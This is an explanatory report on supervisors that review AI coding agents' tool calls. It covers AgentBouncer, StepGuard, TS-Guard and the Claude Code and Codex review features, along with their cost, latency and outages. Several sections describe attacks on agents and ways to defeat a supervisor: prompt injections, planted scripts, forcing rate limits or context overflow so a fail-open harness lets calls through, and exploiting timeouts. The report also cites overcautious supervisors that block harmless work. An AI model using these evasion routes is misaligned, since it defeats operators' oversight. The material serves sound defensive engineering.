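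When a program makes a system call, AgentBouncer first looks for an earlier verdict on the same request. It then checks 60 rules that allow common harmless requests, such as reading shared program libraries. Next, it looks for an earlier approval that covers a whole folder. For example, if a test writes one temporary file, the model can approve the entire temporary folder so that later files don't need separate review. AgentBouncer sends the model only the requests that these steps don't settle, and it discards the stored verdicts when the agent's run ends.

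In tests on ordinary coding tasks, AgentBouncer handled an average of 28,167 requests per task. The rules settled 96.69% of them and stored verdicts settled 3.28%, leaving 7.8 per task for the model. Joos and Pradel estimate that without rules or stored verdicts, the model's decisions would have cost about $13 and taken 25.5 hours per task. With the rules alone, the model would still have made about 930 decisions per task, which would have cost about 45 cents and taken 51 minutes at the average cost and time they measured per decision. The design therefore depends on stored verdicts, even though they settle only a small share of requests.

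They also caused a few mistakes. In one run, the model allowed a harmless command to read a file under `/sys`, where Linux keeps information about the hardware and the kernel, and extended its approval to the whole folder. A malicious tool later read a kernel setting there without review. Such errors accounted for 2 of the study's 36 successful attacks. An attacker could also overwrite a script after AgentBouncer had approved running it, though any new files or servers the script tried to reach would still need approval.

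### What AgentBouncer costs and prevents

Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer against 340 attacks on an agent working on a real software bug. They tried to achieve each of 85 harmful goals, such as stealing data or overwriting credentials, in four ways: with a prompt injection in the task description, a malicious tool, a planted script, and a code repository whose tests trigger the attack. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, served as both the agent and the supervisor.

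AgentBouncer cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 99.41% to 10.59%. In most of the attacks that still succeeded, the harmful step, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere, didn't look clearly dangerous on its own. The agent solved about as many tasks as it did without supervision. AgentBouncer wrongly denied at least one system call in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but most programs kept running, and only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed as a result.

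AgentBouncer needs the model to be usable. When Joos and Pradel removed the model and denied everything outside the 60 rules, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of its tasks because it could no longer save its changes.

On tasks without an attack, AgentBouncer added $0.0036 (38%) to the cost and 47 seconds (79%) to the time. The researchers ran several other defences on the same tasks. AgentSpec applies fixed rules to tool calls. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, was run in two configurations, one of which classified each tool call. AgentSentinel monitors operating system events, has a model check them after they have happened, and kills the program if the model flags a problem.

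| | Model calls per task | Agent's own cost | Defence's cost | Tasks solved | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 0 | $0.0095 | 0 | 71.47% | 99.41% |
| AgentSpec | 0 | $0.0107 | 0 | 63.53% | 28.82% |
| Llama Guard 4 on each tool call | 38.1 | $0.0202 | $0.0087 | 1.18% | 11.47% |
| AgentSentinel | 63.7 | $0.0104 | $0.0338 | 76.47% | 33.82% |
| AgentBouncer | 7.8 | $0.0094 | $0.0037 | 72.94% | 10.59% |

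*All columns except the last refer to tasks without an attack.*

AgentSentinel made 63.7 model calls per task, which added about 3.5 cents (364%) to the cost and about three and a half minutes (356%) to the time. Each call cost roughly the same as one of AgentBouncer's, about a twentieth of a cent, so almost all of the difference in cost comes from how often each system called the model. AgentSentinel also stopped fewer attacks, partly because it reacts only after an event. In 24 cases it killed the program after the full damage was done.

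Each AgentBouncer review is cheap partly because the model is given only the task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for it and the request to be judged. It isn't given the earlier transcript, so *g* is zero in the formula above and the cost rises only in proportion to the number of reviews. But the model therefore can't connect a request with something the agent did ten steps earlier.

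False blocks also raise the cost, because the agent uses more tokens looking for another way. When Llama Guard 4 blocked 71.57% of harmless tool calls, the agent's cost more than doubled, to $0.0202, and the agent solved almost nothing. Even AgentSpec, which uses no model and costs nothing to run, raised the agent's cost by 12%. An operator who counts only the supervisor's tokens will underestimate what an overcautious supervisor costs.

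The percentages are high largely because the agent itself cost so little. It cost less than a cent per task, so adding $0.0036 for supervision increased the cost by 38%. If a more expensive agent spent $1 on a task and Luna still made 7.8 decisions, supervision would add only 0.36%. But a $1 task would probably involve more actions and so more decisions, and if the supervisor also ran on the more expensive model, the increase could return to about 38%. The number of model calls per task is a better starting point for estimating another agent's supervision costs than either the percentage or the dollar amount.

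The 79% increase in time is also relative to a small baseline, since the unsupervised agent needed only 60 seconds per task. Waiting for the model accounts for about 25 of the 47 added seconds. The rest presumably comes from intercepting thousands of system calls, and a faster model wouldn't reduce that time.

### Who pays for the reviews

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the classifier's tokens. It planned to do the same for Enterprise, the Claude API and outside cloud platforms within about a month. In late September, however, its documentation still said the classifier's calls counted towards those customers' token usage. Anthropic did not mention charges in its 22 October update.

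Customers who pay by the token should therefore include the classifier in their budgets until Anthropic confirms the change. The details of caching also matter most to them, because a cache that keeps expiring directly raises their bills.

Codex users have had trouble finding out what they pay for reviews. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, one user reported that their dashboard showed 12,092 turns over the past month, with far more from Auto-review than from the models they had chosen. The user asked whether the Auto-review turns counted towards paid usage or rate limits. Another member suggested turning Auto-review off or loosening its policy if it used too many tokens, but the replies didn't settle the billing question.

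A large share of turns doesn't necessarily mean a large share of the cost. A short review and a long stretch of coding may each count as one turn, even if the coding uses a hundred times as many tokens. To find out what Auto-review costs, the user would need each model's token counts, split into new input, cached input and output.

When users aren't charged for reviews, the provider has to absorb the cost or recover it through subscription prices. For a million sessions a day like the 50-call example, the reviews would come to about $250,000 a day at list prices with caching, though the provider's own costs would presumably be lower. The reviews also use computing capacity that could serve other requests. The provider therefore has a reason to use a smaller supervisor model or review fewer calls, and subscribers may not notice the change.

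## How much delay supervision adds

Subscribers who pay nothing for the supervisor's tokens still have to wait for its verdicts whenever it reviews tool calls before execution.

### The parts of one review

The waiting time for one review is roughly

*N* + *Q* + *i* × *r* + *o* × *w*

where *N* is the time the request and the verdict spend on the network, and *Q* is the time the request spends in the provider's queue. The model then reads *i* input tokens at *r* seconds each and writes *o* output tokens at *w* seconds each.

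A model takes far longer to write a token than to read one. The whole prompt exists before the model starts, so it can process many prompt tokens at once. It has to write its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

Suppose that the network and the queue take 0.05 seconds each, and that the supervisor reads 10,000 tokens per second and writes 100. In the 50-call session from the previous section, the supervisor's prompt averages 17,750 tokens. If prompt caching works, the supervisor processes only about 500 new tokens at each review after the first.

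| | One-token verdict | 200 tokens of reasoning and verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Caching works | 0.16 seconds | 2.15 seconds |
| Caching fails | 1.89 seconds | 3.88 seconds |

With caching, the one-token verdict is about 13 times as fast, but without caching it is only about twice as fast, because reading the prompt then takes most of the time. A harness that keeps losing its cache therefore gains much less speed from asking for very short verdicts.

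Two-stage review keeps most of the speed of a one-token verdict. If the first stage flags 8.5% of harmless calls, as in auto mode, a harmless call in the example with caching would wait 0.34 seconds on average (0.16 + 0.085 × 2.1). Most harmless calls would wait 0.16 seconds, and the flagged ones about 2.3 seconds.

### How the waits add up

The total delay depends on how many reviews must happen one after another. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks for all their orders from the past 30 days. The agent can look up the customer's record and today's date at the same time, since neither lookup depends on the other's result. It can't request the orders until it has the date.

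If each review takes one second and the supervisor reviews the two lookups at the same time, the three reviews add two seconds. The agent waits only for the slowest review in each round of simultaneous calls, but the delays from successive rounds add up. Correct runs in this benchmark need about two rounds on average, and the longest need at least seven.

Coding agents often work in much longer chains of calls. An agent fixing a bug has to read the error message before it knows which file to open, and open the file before it can change a line. If 50 such calls each wait two seconds for a review, the session takes 100 seconds longer.

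### Measured delays

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to judge an agent's tool calls. They timed it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as email and banking while exposed to text planted to misdirect it. The model reviewed every call the agent proposed, taking an average of 599.9 milliseconds and 195.5 output tokens per review. With an average of 4.22 reviews per task, supervision took 2.53 seconds, or 7.24% of the task time.

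These figures imply that a whole task took about 35 seconds, so the same reviews would take up a larger share of a faster agent's time. The researchers ran the supervisors with vLLM, a program for serving language models. They trained StepGuard on four Nvidia H200 processors, but they don't state which processors they used for the timing.

Much of the 599.9 milliseconds probably went into writing, because the prompt calls for four to seven sentences of analysis before the verdict. If writing had taken all of it, each token would have taken about 3 milliseconds, and a verdict without the analysis would have been almost instant. Reading also took some of the time, so dropping the analysis would save less than that, but Zheng and colleagues didn't time reading separately.

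The paper also reports times for two larger supervisors, each with about 7 billion parameters. TS-Guard took 916.3 milliseconds per review and ShieldAgent-THU took 896.3. StepGuard wrote only 12% fewer tokens than TS-Guard but finished in 35% less time, so its smaller size probably explains more of the speed difference than its shorter answers do.

A supervisor's time per review can understate the delay it causes, because the number of reviews per task also varies. ShieldAgent-THU took about one and a half times as long per review as StepGuard, but it added 5.25 seconds per task, twice as much as StepGuard, because the agent went through 5.86 reviews per task instead of 4.22. False blocks are a likely reason for the extra reviews, since an agent usually tries again after a block and ShieldAgent-THU judged only 42.3% of safe examples correctly in another of the study's tests.

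More elaborate supervisors take longer still. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares its own supervisor, TS-Guard, with AGrail, an agent-style supervisor that works through a checklist of safety conditions. On the paper's test set, TS-Guard took 1.36 seconds per review and AGrail took 8.75. The paper describes the gap as roughly eightfold, but its figures give a ratio of about 6.4. The experiments ran on a machine with eight Nvidia H20 processors, although AGrail used GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model that runs only on a provider's servers.

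A fairer comparison is between AGrail and GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt, which took 1.98 seconds. Both use the same model, so most of the extra 6.8 seconds should come from AGrail's longer procedure. AGrail was only slightly more accurate. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed harmful calls and false alarms, was 85.75 compared with 84.80 on one set of agent records, and 58.05 compared with 56.59 on another. TS-Guard scored 90.16 and 86.18, which suggests that training a supervisor for the job can help more than giving a general model extra time. However, Mou and colleagues were testing their own model.

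Supervision can shorten a run that is under attack. In AgentDojo, a GPT-4o agent took 6.37 steps per task without supervision and 3.79 with TS-Guard's feedback. Mou and colleagues attribute the difference to unsupervised agents pursuing the attacker's goals as well as the user's. At 1.36 seconds per review, the supervised agent would wait about 5 seconds per task but take about 2.6 fewer steps, so it would finish sooner if a step normally took more than two seconds. Attacks are rare in ordinary work, so the reviews usually only add delay.

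*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested supervisors on an agent that does chores in a simulated home. With GPT-4o planning the chores, it measured how long each supervisor took on harmless tasks, excluding the planner's and simulator's time.

| Supervisor | How it decides | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Matches actions against fixed rules | 0.00 |
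| Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard | Call one trained model per check | 0.12 to 0.60 |
| RoboGuard | Uses a model to turn safety rules into formal logic for each scene | 7.59 |
| MADRA | Has several model agents debate the instruction | 9.72 |
| RoboSafe | Uses a model to reason about every action | 22.81 |

RoboSafe was the slowest supervisor and prevented the most harm. Only 5.75% of malicious instructions led to the intended damage, compared with 35.55% under AgentSpec and 47.74% with no supervisor. But RoboSafe also blocked 91% of harmless instructions, and the agent completed only 11.33% of its harmless tasks. The fastest model-based supervisors offered a more usable balance between preventing harm and allowing harmless work. For example, when Llama Guard checked only the text of the instruction, 20.10% of malicious instructions led to damage and it blocked 2.68% of harmless ones.

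### Why the studies can't be combined in one ranking

TS-Guard took 1.36 seconds per review in Mou and colleagues' test but 0.92 seconds in Zheng and colleagues' test, even though it wrote more tokens in the second (221.5 on average, against 202.35). The model was the same, so the gap must come from the test conditions, such as the processors, the length of the transcripts or the number of requests running at once. These conditions alone could make a supervisor in one study look a third faster than a supervisor in the other.

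The figures also measure different things. StepGuard's figure is for reviewing one tool call, while RoboSafe's 22.81 seconds cover every action in a household task. If a task had ten actions, RoboSafe would need about 2.3 seconds per action, which is much closer to the other studies' figures. MADRA's 9.72 seconds are for a debate about a single instruction at the start.

Whole-task times are also misleading because a blocked task ends early and so looks fast. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one version of EMBGuard appeared to make the agent 4% faster than with no supervisor. The delay also depends on the agent. RoboSafe multiplied the time for harmless tasks by 4.45 when GPT-4o planned the chores, and by 20.40 when DeepSeek-V3.2 did.

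Such figures, including AgentBouncer's 79% time overhead, are safest to use for comparing supervisors within one study. To get a figure for a particular agent, an operator has to time the supervisor on that agent's transcripts, and should record the slow reviews as well as the average.

### Rare slow responses

Some reviews take far longer than average, because a busy provider may queue a request for many seconds or the model may write an unusually long answer. When Mou and colleagues used the general model Qwen3-8B as a supervisor, its reviews averaged 615 tokens, but the longest was 2,022. TS-Guard never wrote more than about 350, so its reviews should vary less in length.

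As with false blocks, the chance of at least one slow response grows with the number of reviews in a session. If each review has an independent 1% chance of being slow, that chance is about 39% in 50 reviews (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and more than 99% in 500.

Suppose one review in 100 takes twenty seconds and the rest take one second. The average delay is only 1.19 seconds, which would look harmless, but about two in five sessions with 50 reviews each would include at least one twenty-second pause.

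A harness can reduce these pauses by sending a second copy of a review when the first hasn't come back within, say, two seconds, and using whichever verdict arrives first. About 1% of reviews would need a second copy, so the extra cost is small. If delays to the two copies were independent, both would be slow in only one in 10,000 reviews. But an overloaded provider is likely to delay both, so the gain will be smaller unless the second copy goes to different servers. The harness can also stop waiting after a fixed time, but it then needs a rule for handling the unreviewed call.

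### Phone calls, coding sessions and overnight runs

How much a delay matters depends on the kind of work. The table applies Mou and colleagues' times for TS-Guard and AGrail to three hypothetical cases in which reviews must run one at a time.

| | Reviews in sequence | At 1.36 seconds each | At 8.75 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question in a phone call | 2 | 2.7 seconds | 17.5 seconds |
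| Interactive coding session | 50 | 68 seconds | 7.3 minutes |
| Overnight run | 500 | 11 minutes | 73 minutes |

When a caller asks a voice agent about recent orders, supervision adds silence to the time the agent already needs to look up the orders and compose an answer. Almost three seconds is awkward, and seventeen is long enough for the caller to wonder whether the line has dropped. The agent can say that it is checking, but that only covers a short gap. Slow reviews matter most here, because with two reviews per question and a 1% chance that each is slow, about one question in fifty would lead to a long silence.

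A delay of 68 seconds spread over a half-hour coding session is less than 4% of the time, and the developer may not notice it while the agent is also running tests and writing code. More than seven minutes of delay is harder to ignore. A single twenty-second pause may lose more than twenty seconds, because a developer who turns to something else may not come back for several minutes.

An overnight run can tolerate much more delay. Eleven minutes is about 2% of an eight-hour night, and 73 minutes is about 15%, which matters only if the job would otherwise finish just before morning. Five slow responses of twenty seconds each would add less than two minutes. A more accurate supervisor is usually worth a longer wait here, because one false block can leave the agent stuck until morning and waste more time than all the reviews combined.

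### Smaller supervisors and earlier checks

The simplest way to shorten a review is to use a smaller model, which needs less time for each token but may miss more. In Zheng and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, attacks succeeded 25.1% of the time without a supervisor. Supervision by Qwen3-4B, a small general model, reduced this to 12.3%. StepGuard, which they made by training Qwen3-4B on about 7,000 examples, reduced it to 1.2%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did with no supervisor.

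The training itself took only about eight hours of processor time, but it prepared StepGuard better for some situations than others. On AgentDyn, which has longer and less predictable tasks, 9.3% of attacks still succeeded and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73.3% to 66.7%. StepGuard also passed a record in which the agent submitted work under another person's identity. It checked for planted instructions, leaks and damage to systems, found none, and missed the impersonation. A larger general model might make fewer such mistakes, though GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower than StepGuard on the study's tests of individual tool calls.

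Checking earlier can also save time when the supervisor is going to block the task. In the household tests, Llama Guard could read either the instruction, before the agent made a plan, or the finished plan. Tasks it blocked after reading the instruction took 2% to 6% of the time they would have taken without a supervisor. Tasks it blocked after reading the plan took 30% to 88% of that time, because the agent had already done the planning.

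The early check also had a lower rate of false blocks, 2.68% against 21.67%, and let through slightly fewer malicious instructions. The early check works when the danger is in the user's own request, as it was in these tests. If an agent reads a planted instruction on a web page during a harmless task, a check of the original request can't detect it.

### Several checks at once

A developer may want one supervisor to look for leaked secrets, another for destructive commands and a third for actions outside the user's request. Running them one after another would triple the wait. Naik and colleagues instead ran three checks at the same time before each step of their agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for all three. One looked for invalid arguments, one for a necessary tool the agent had skipped, and one for redundant or irrelevant calls. If any check found a problem, the agent received the combined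 feedback and could revise its plan up to twice before the harness blocked the call and alerted a person.

These checks were meant to catch ordinary mistakes more than attacks. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, they made 30 of the 151 failed scenarios succeed and 2 of the 429 successful ones fail. Naik and colleagues don't report how long the checks took. In principle the agent waits only for the slowest of the three checks and for any revisions.

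Parallel checks use more tokens, because each supervisor has to read the transcript. They also make slow steps more common. If each of three checks has an independent 1% chance of being slow, about 3% of steps will be slow. The chance of at least one slow step in 50 rises from 39% with one check to 78% with three. False blocks add up in the same way when any one check can stop the call. Three independent checks that each wrongly block 0.4% of harmless calls would together block about 1.2%.

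### Starting reversible work before the verdict

The harness can also start a tool call while the supervisor is still reviewing it, if it can undo the call completely. If the call takes *E* seconds and the review takes *R*, the agent waits for the longer of the two instead of *E* + *R*. A two-second review therefore adds no delay to a test suite that runs for a minute. Opening a file takes only a few milliseconds, so starting it early saves almost no time.

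To save time on short calls, the harness would have to give the agent the result immediately and let it work out its next step during the review. A model often takes several seconds to decide on its next step, so many reviews would finish in that time and add no delay. The harness would still hold back any call it couldn't undo until all the earlier verdicts had arrived. If the reviewer blocked one of those earlier calls, the harness would have to restore the files and remove the call's result, along with everything the agent wrote after seeing it, from the session.

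This makes the harness more complicated, and when a call is blocked, the agent loses all the work it did after that call. It is also hard to know in advance which calls are reversible. A test suite can contain a script that deletes files or sends data to a server, so the harness would have to run the suite on a copy of the project with no network access. Caper also runs commands in a sealed copy of the workspace, but its review starts only after the run ends. Web requests are a poor fit even when they only fetch a page, because the address can contain a password and the harness can't undo the request once it is sent.

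### Review after the fact

The agent doesn't have to wait for the supervisor if its calls are reviewed after they run. The supervisor can read the record after every call, after every few calls or at the end of the session. If it finds a problem, the harness can stop the agent, restore files from a backup, cancel an access token or alert a person.

The agent can do more damage in the meantime if the supervisor reads the record less often. If it reads after every tenth call, an average of 4.5 more calls follow a harmful one before the review starts. The agent also keeps working while the supervisor reads, unless the harness pauses it. More frequent reviews shorten this gap but use more tokens.

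Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard for both kinds of review. In one finished record, the user had asked an agent to read a Twitter post. The post contained an instruction to create a network policy blocking Amazon, eBay, PayPal and Shopify, and the agent tried to create it. StepGuard correctly identified the second step as the unsafe one. On a live network, an administrator could have deleted the policy after such a review, but the company's staff might have lost access to those sites until then. If the planted text had asked for a customer list instead, the later review could have led the company to warn its customers, but it couldn't have recovered the data.

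A supervisor that reviews a finished record can see what each call did and how the steps fit together, which it can't see from a single pending call. This helps with harm that builds up gradually, such as when an agent collects private details in several harmless-looking searches and then puts them into one document. If the document is still on the user's machine at the time of the review, it can be deleted, but a review after the agent has emailed it is too late to help.

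## What happens when the supervisor's provider fails

When tool calls must wait for the supervisor's verdict, the agent can work only while the supervisor is working. Engineers call such parts components in series, meaning that the whole system stops when any one of them stops. If the supervisor instead reviews records afterward, the agent can keep working during an outage and the reviews can catch up later.

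### How availability multiplies

If the agent's service is available for a share *A* of the time, the supervisor's service is available for a share *S*, and they fail independently, both are available for *A* × *S* of the time. For example, if each is available 99.5% of the time, both are available about 99.0% of the time. In a 30-day month, the agent would be down for 3.6 hours on its own, or about 7.2 hours if it required the supervisor.

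The risk to a single session grows with the number of reviews. If each review had an independent 0.5% chance of failing, for example, a session of 50 reviews would have about a 22% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.995⁵⁰), and a session of four would have about a 2% chance.

Real failures tend to cluster, which changes this comparison. If the same 0.5% consists of one-hour outages, one every 200 hours on average, a half-hour session of 50 calls has about a 0.75% chance of running into one (1.5 ÷ 200). Reviewing only calls 10, 20, 30 and 40 lowers this only to 0.65%, because they still span 18 minutes. Narrow supervision therefore helps much more against scattered errors than against long outages.

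Anthropic's own figures suggest that 99.5% uptime is a reasonable assumption. On its status page, Anthropic (2026) reported uptime of 99.46% for the Claude API and 99.38% for Claude Code over the 90 days to 26 August, or about 12 hours of downtime for the API. For the 90 days to 10 June, it had reported 99.17% and 99.02%, or about 18 hours of downtime for the API.

OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% uptime for its APIs and 100% for Codex between December 2025 and March 2026. It cautions that these figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, so uptime may differ for individual customers. Neither company's figures measure how often a supervisor's reviews fail, since a review may succeed during a partial outage or time out when no outage is reported.

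### Retries, timeouts and rate limits

One retry is enough for most scattered failures. If each attempt independently fails 0.5% of the time, two attempts in a row fail 0.0025% of the time. Allowing one retry per review would reduce the chance of at least one failed review in a 50-review session from 22% to about 0.1%.

Repeating a review is safe because a verdict changes nothing by itself, but repeating the agent's own request could run a tool call twice. For this reason, Claude Code doesn't resend the request if the agent's response breaks off after a complete tool call. According to Anthropic, it keeps the finished part and continues from there.

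During an outage, immediate retries only add to the load, so harnesses usually wait longer after each failure (exponential backoff). Claude Code retries most temporary failures this way up to ten times. For unattended jobs, Anthropic offers a setting that retries rate-limit and overload errors indefinitely and other temporary errors up to 300 times over about three hours. That averages 36 seconds per retry, so the standard ten retries probably last no more than about six minutes. These limits apply to Claude Code's model requests in general, and the classifier's requests may follow a shorter schedule.

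The harness also needs a timeout for each review. Claude Code's default request timeout is ten minutes, which suits an agent writing a long program better than a supervisor writing a one-token verdict. But a short timeout turns slow reviews into failed ones. In the earlier example, where one review in 100 takes twenty seconds, a five-second timeout would cut off at least one review in about 39% of 50-review sessions. With one retry, a review would time out twice in only about 0.5% of sessions, if the delays are independent.

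A supervisor can also fail while its provider is working normally if the customer reaches a rate limit, a cap on how much one account can send in a given time. In the 50-call session used in earlier sections, the supervisor reads 887,500 tokens, or about 30,000 a minute if the session lasts half an hour. Supervising ten such agents on one account would add about 300,000 tokens a minute. When rate-limit errors persist, Anthropic recommends running fewer subagents in parallel, requesting a higher limit, or using a smaller model for large scripted jobs.

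### Failing closed, failing open and the alternatives

If the retries run out, the harness can block the call, allow it, ask a person, or send it to a backup supervisor.

Blocking the call, or failing closed, stops an unattended run from doing anything that needs review until the supervisor recovers. If 0.5% of reviews fail, the share of harmless calls blocked rises from auto mode's 0.4% to about 0.9%. An attacker who causes the failure can stop the work but can't get a harmful call through. The failure is still an indirect danger, because a frustrated user may turn supervision off.

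Failing open, which means allowing the call when the supervisor is unavailable, keeps an unattended run going. If failures are random, this adds little risk. With auto mode's 17% miss rate and a 0.5% failure rate, the overall miss rate rises only to 17.4%.

Suppose 1 call in 1,000 is harmful. Over 100,000 reviews, failing open lets through about 0.4 more harmful calls than failing closed, while failing closed blocks about 500 more harmless ones. Failing closed is then worthwhile only if a harmful call does more than about 1,200 times as much damage as an extra block. If a block causes only a ten-second delay because a retry soon succeeds, a harmful call would have to do as much damage as a delay of more than about 3.3 hours. If each block causes an hour's delay, that threshold rises to about 50 days.

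But failures may not be random. An attacker who can make the supervisor fail at the right moment raises the miss rate for that call from 17% to 100%. The attacker may not need any access to the provider. A prompt injection could cause the agent to start dozens of subagents until the supervisor reaches its rate limit, or to write commands so long that the transcript no longer fits in the supervisor's context window. Failing open is therefore reasonable only for actions that the harness can fully undo, and the harness should record those actions for later review.

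Asking a person works well when one is available and paying attention. In an unattended run, the request waits until someone returns, or the harness has to block the call. An attacker who causes the failure may face a weaker reviewer, since the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the planted commands. A long outage could also tire the person with many requests in a row.

A backup supervisor lets an unattended run continue after a short delay. If the main supervisor and the backup are each available 99.5% of the time and fail independently, both are down for only about a minute a month. If the backup misses more harmful calls than the main supervisor, an attacker may still gain something by disabling the main one. The backup therefore needs its own tests for misses and false blocks, run with the policy it will use. The harness also needs a rule for when both are down, which should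 block irreversible actions.

### What Claude Code does without a verdict

Claude Code mostly fails closed. Anthropic's *Error reference*, in its May 2026 version, listed separate messages for an overloaded classifier, an unreadable verdict and a transcript that was too long. By late November, the documentation described these consequences:

| Problem | Wording of the message in May | What happens by late November |
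|---|---|---|
| The classifier's model is unavailable | "temporarily unavailable, so auto mode cannot determine the safety of" the action | The action doesn't run, and the agent usually tries again |
| Claude Code can't read the verdict | "could not evaluate this action and is blocking it for safety" | The action doesn't run, but another attempt usually works |
| The transcript is too long and Claude Code can't condense it | "classifier transcript exceeded context window" | A user gets an ordinary permission prompt. In most unattended runs, the action doesn't run but the agent continues |

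Newer versions often display the reason the model is unavailable, such as a rate limit, an overload or a failed connection. This helps the user decide whether to wait for the provider or check their own network.

File reads and most edits in the project folder don't need the classifier, so they continue in all three cases. The agent can keep writing code during an outage, but it can't run most shell commands. By the end of a long outage, it may have made many changes without testing any of them. An operator can reduce this problem with a narrow rule that allows a command such as `npm test`, because, according to Anthropic, calls that match such a rule don't go to the classifier.

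In May, Anthropic's Claude Code aborted an unattended run if the transcript grew too long, on the reasoning that it would only get longer and retrying couldn't help. Claude Code now tries to condense the conversation first, and if that fails, it refuses the action awaiting review and lets the run continue. The agent can still finish any work that doesn't need review, but a run that ends normally may have left part of the job undone, so an operator should check the record for actions refused because they couldn't be reviewed.

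A separate safety filter on Anthropic's API can also refuse the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation, such as malicious code that an engineer pasted in for analysis. Retrying would send the same text and trigger the filter again. Claude Code denies the action, tells the agent that the denial is not a judgment about the action's safety, and tells it to work on something else. The user can approve the action by switching to another permission mode, or start a new conversation without the text.

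These refusals don't count toward the limits on repeated denials, although they did before version 2.1.225. An attacker could still use them to disrupt the work by planting text that triggers the filter. If that text gets into the classifier's transcript, for example because the agent copies it into a command, every later action that needs review could fail until the text is gone.

Claude Code is more permissive when the filter blocks the final review of a subagent's work. It still delivers the subagent's results to the main agent, with a warning that they are unreviewed and should be treated as untrusted. The classifier has normally reviewed the subagent's individual actions by then, so this is less serious than letting an unreviewed command run. But protection against a subagent that was compromised partway through then depends on how the main agent responds to the warning.

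Anthropic has also introduced a form of auto mode in which the server handles the safety check and Claude Code doesn't send a separate classifier request. If the server returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action and sometimes delays the agent's next attempt. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it ends the agent's current turn, and an unattended run stops and reports an error. Before version 2.1.280, Claude Code had no such limit, so an agent could keep proposing actions throughout an outage.

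A verdict can fail to arrive even when the server is working normally. A company may route its traffic through a gateway, a program between its users and the provider, and the gateway can cut responses short. Waiting won't fix this. Anthropic suggests checking the gateway or setting `CLAUDE_CODE_AUTO_MODE_SERVER=0`, which makes Claude Code send its own classifier requests again.

### Timeouts in Codex

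Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial, so the agent can respond differently to each. After a timeout, requesting the same action again may be better than looking for a safer alternative. An agent that confused the two could abandon a good plan because of a slow server. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (Vaughan, 2026) also describes separate guidance about timeouts in the session history that users see.

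The distinction also affects the limit on consecutive denials. If a timeout resets the count, as an approval does, an agent could receive two denials, a timeout and another denial without reaching the limit of three. An attacker who could cause timeouts might give the agent more attempts, though Codex's limit on total denials would still apply.

One review in Codex can also involve several model requests, because the supervisor can run read-only checks when it needs more context. OpenAI says this is rare. If a review needed three requests and each failed 0.5% of the time, about 1.5% of such reviews would fail without retries. Work that stays inside the sandbox can continue while the supervisor is down, as Claude Code's file edits can.

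### Missing models and switched-off features

Retries don't help if the customer can't use the supervisor's model. On Amazon Bedrock, which gives AWS customers access to models from several companies, a customer's account may not be allowed to run the model that auto mode uses as its classifier. Every review then fails until an administrator grants access. Claude Code also lets operators choose the classifier's model with `CLAUDE_CODE_AUTO_MODE_MODEL`, and every review fails if they enter a model that their provider doesn't offer.

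Before version 2.1.216, an expired or replaced access token could also disable the classifier, and auto mode then denied every action that needed review until Claude Code refreshed the token. Claude Code now refreshes the token and repeats the request once.

Codex users have reported a similar problem with a model name. Vaughan explains that the supervisor originally used `gpt-5.4`, the same model as the main agent. OpenAI then gave the supervisor's model a separate name, `codex-auto-review`, so that the company could change the underlying model without updating the program on users' machines. But another provider may offer the main agent's model and not recognize this internal name.

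Aident AI's *Codex Auto-Review Model Not Found* describes an agent that answers normally until it asks to leave the sandbox. Codex then reports that the requested model doesn't exist and blocks the action. The guide mentions outside providers, Microsoft's cloud platform and some connections that use an API key. It traces the problem to issue 37664 in OpenAI's public Codex repository and also lists issues 25395, 21928 and 19420. Aident AI sells software that connects agents to other tools, and its guide is a summary of user reports. OpenAI's May documentation for Auto-review doesn't mention the fault.

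Aident AI's guide recommends sending approval requests to the user until the problem is fixed. This keeps the sandbox in place but is little help when nobody is there to answer them. The guide sensibly warns against pointing the missing model name to an ordinary chat model, since that would mean installing an untested backup supervisor. It also warns against giving Codex full access, which would remove the protection along with the error.

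A provider can also turn supervision off deliberately. Anthropic can disable auto mode from its servers, and a session that receives this instruction keeps auto mode off until it ends. A new session that would have used auto mode starts in manual mode instead. Someone at the keyboard can then approve actions one at a time, but a scripted job has nobody to answer the prompts, so a company that depends on scheduled runs should test them in manual mode beforehand.

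### Documented outages

An outage on 16 August 2026 shows how the agent and supervisor can fail together. Anthropic's status page reported a problem with claude.ai, the developer console, the API, Claude Code and Cowork. The company began investigating at 21:58 UTC and marked it resolved at 22:34. A Claude Code agent would probably have had trouble continuing during those 36 minutes even without a supervisor.

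The next day at 13:56 UTC, Anthropic was investigating errors on Claude Opus 5. At 14:25, it reported that Opus 5 was working but Sonnet 5 was degraded, and it marked the incident as resolved at 15:29. By late September, Sonnet 5 was auto mode's default classifier. If it already had that role in August, an Opus 5 agent may have been able to propose actions while the classifier reviewing them was degraded.

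Anthropic had also investigated earlier errors on Sonnet 5, starting at 06:47 UTC on 17 July, and was still working on a fix at 07:10, according to its *Elevated errors on Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5* (2026). The errors affected the API and Claude Code, among other services. None of these incident reports mentions auto mode, so it isn't known whether any reviews failed.

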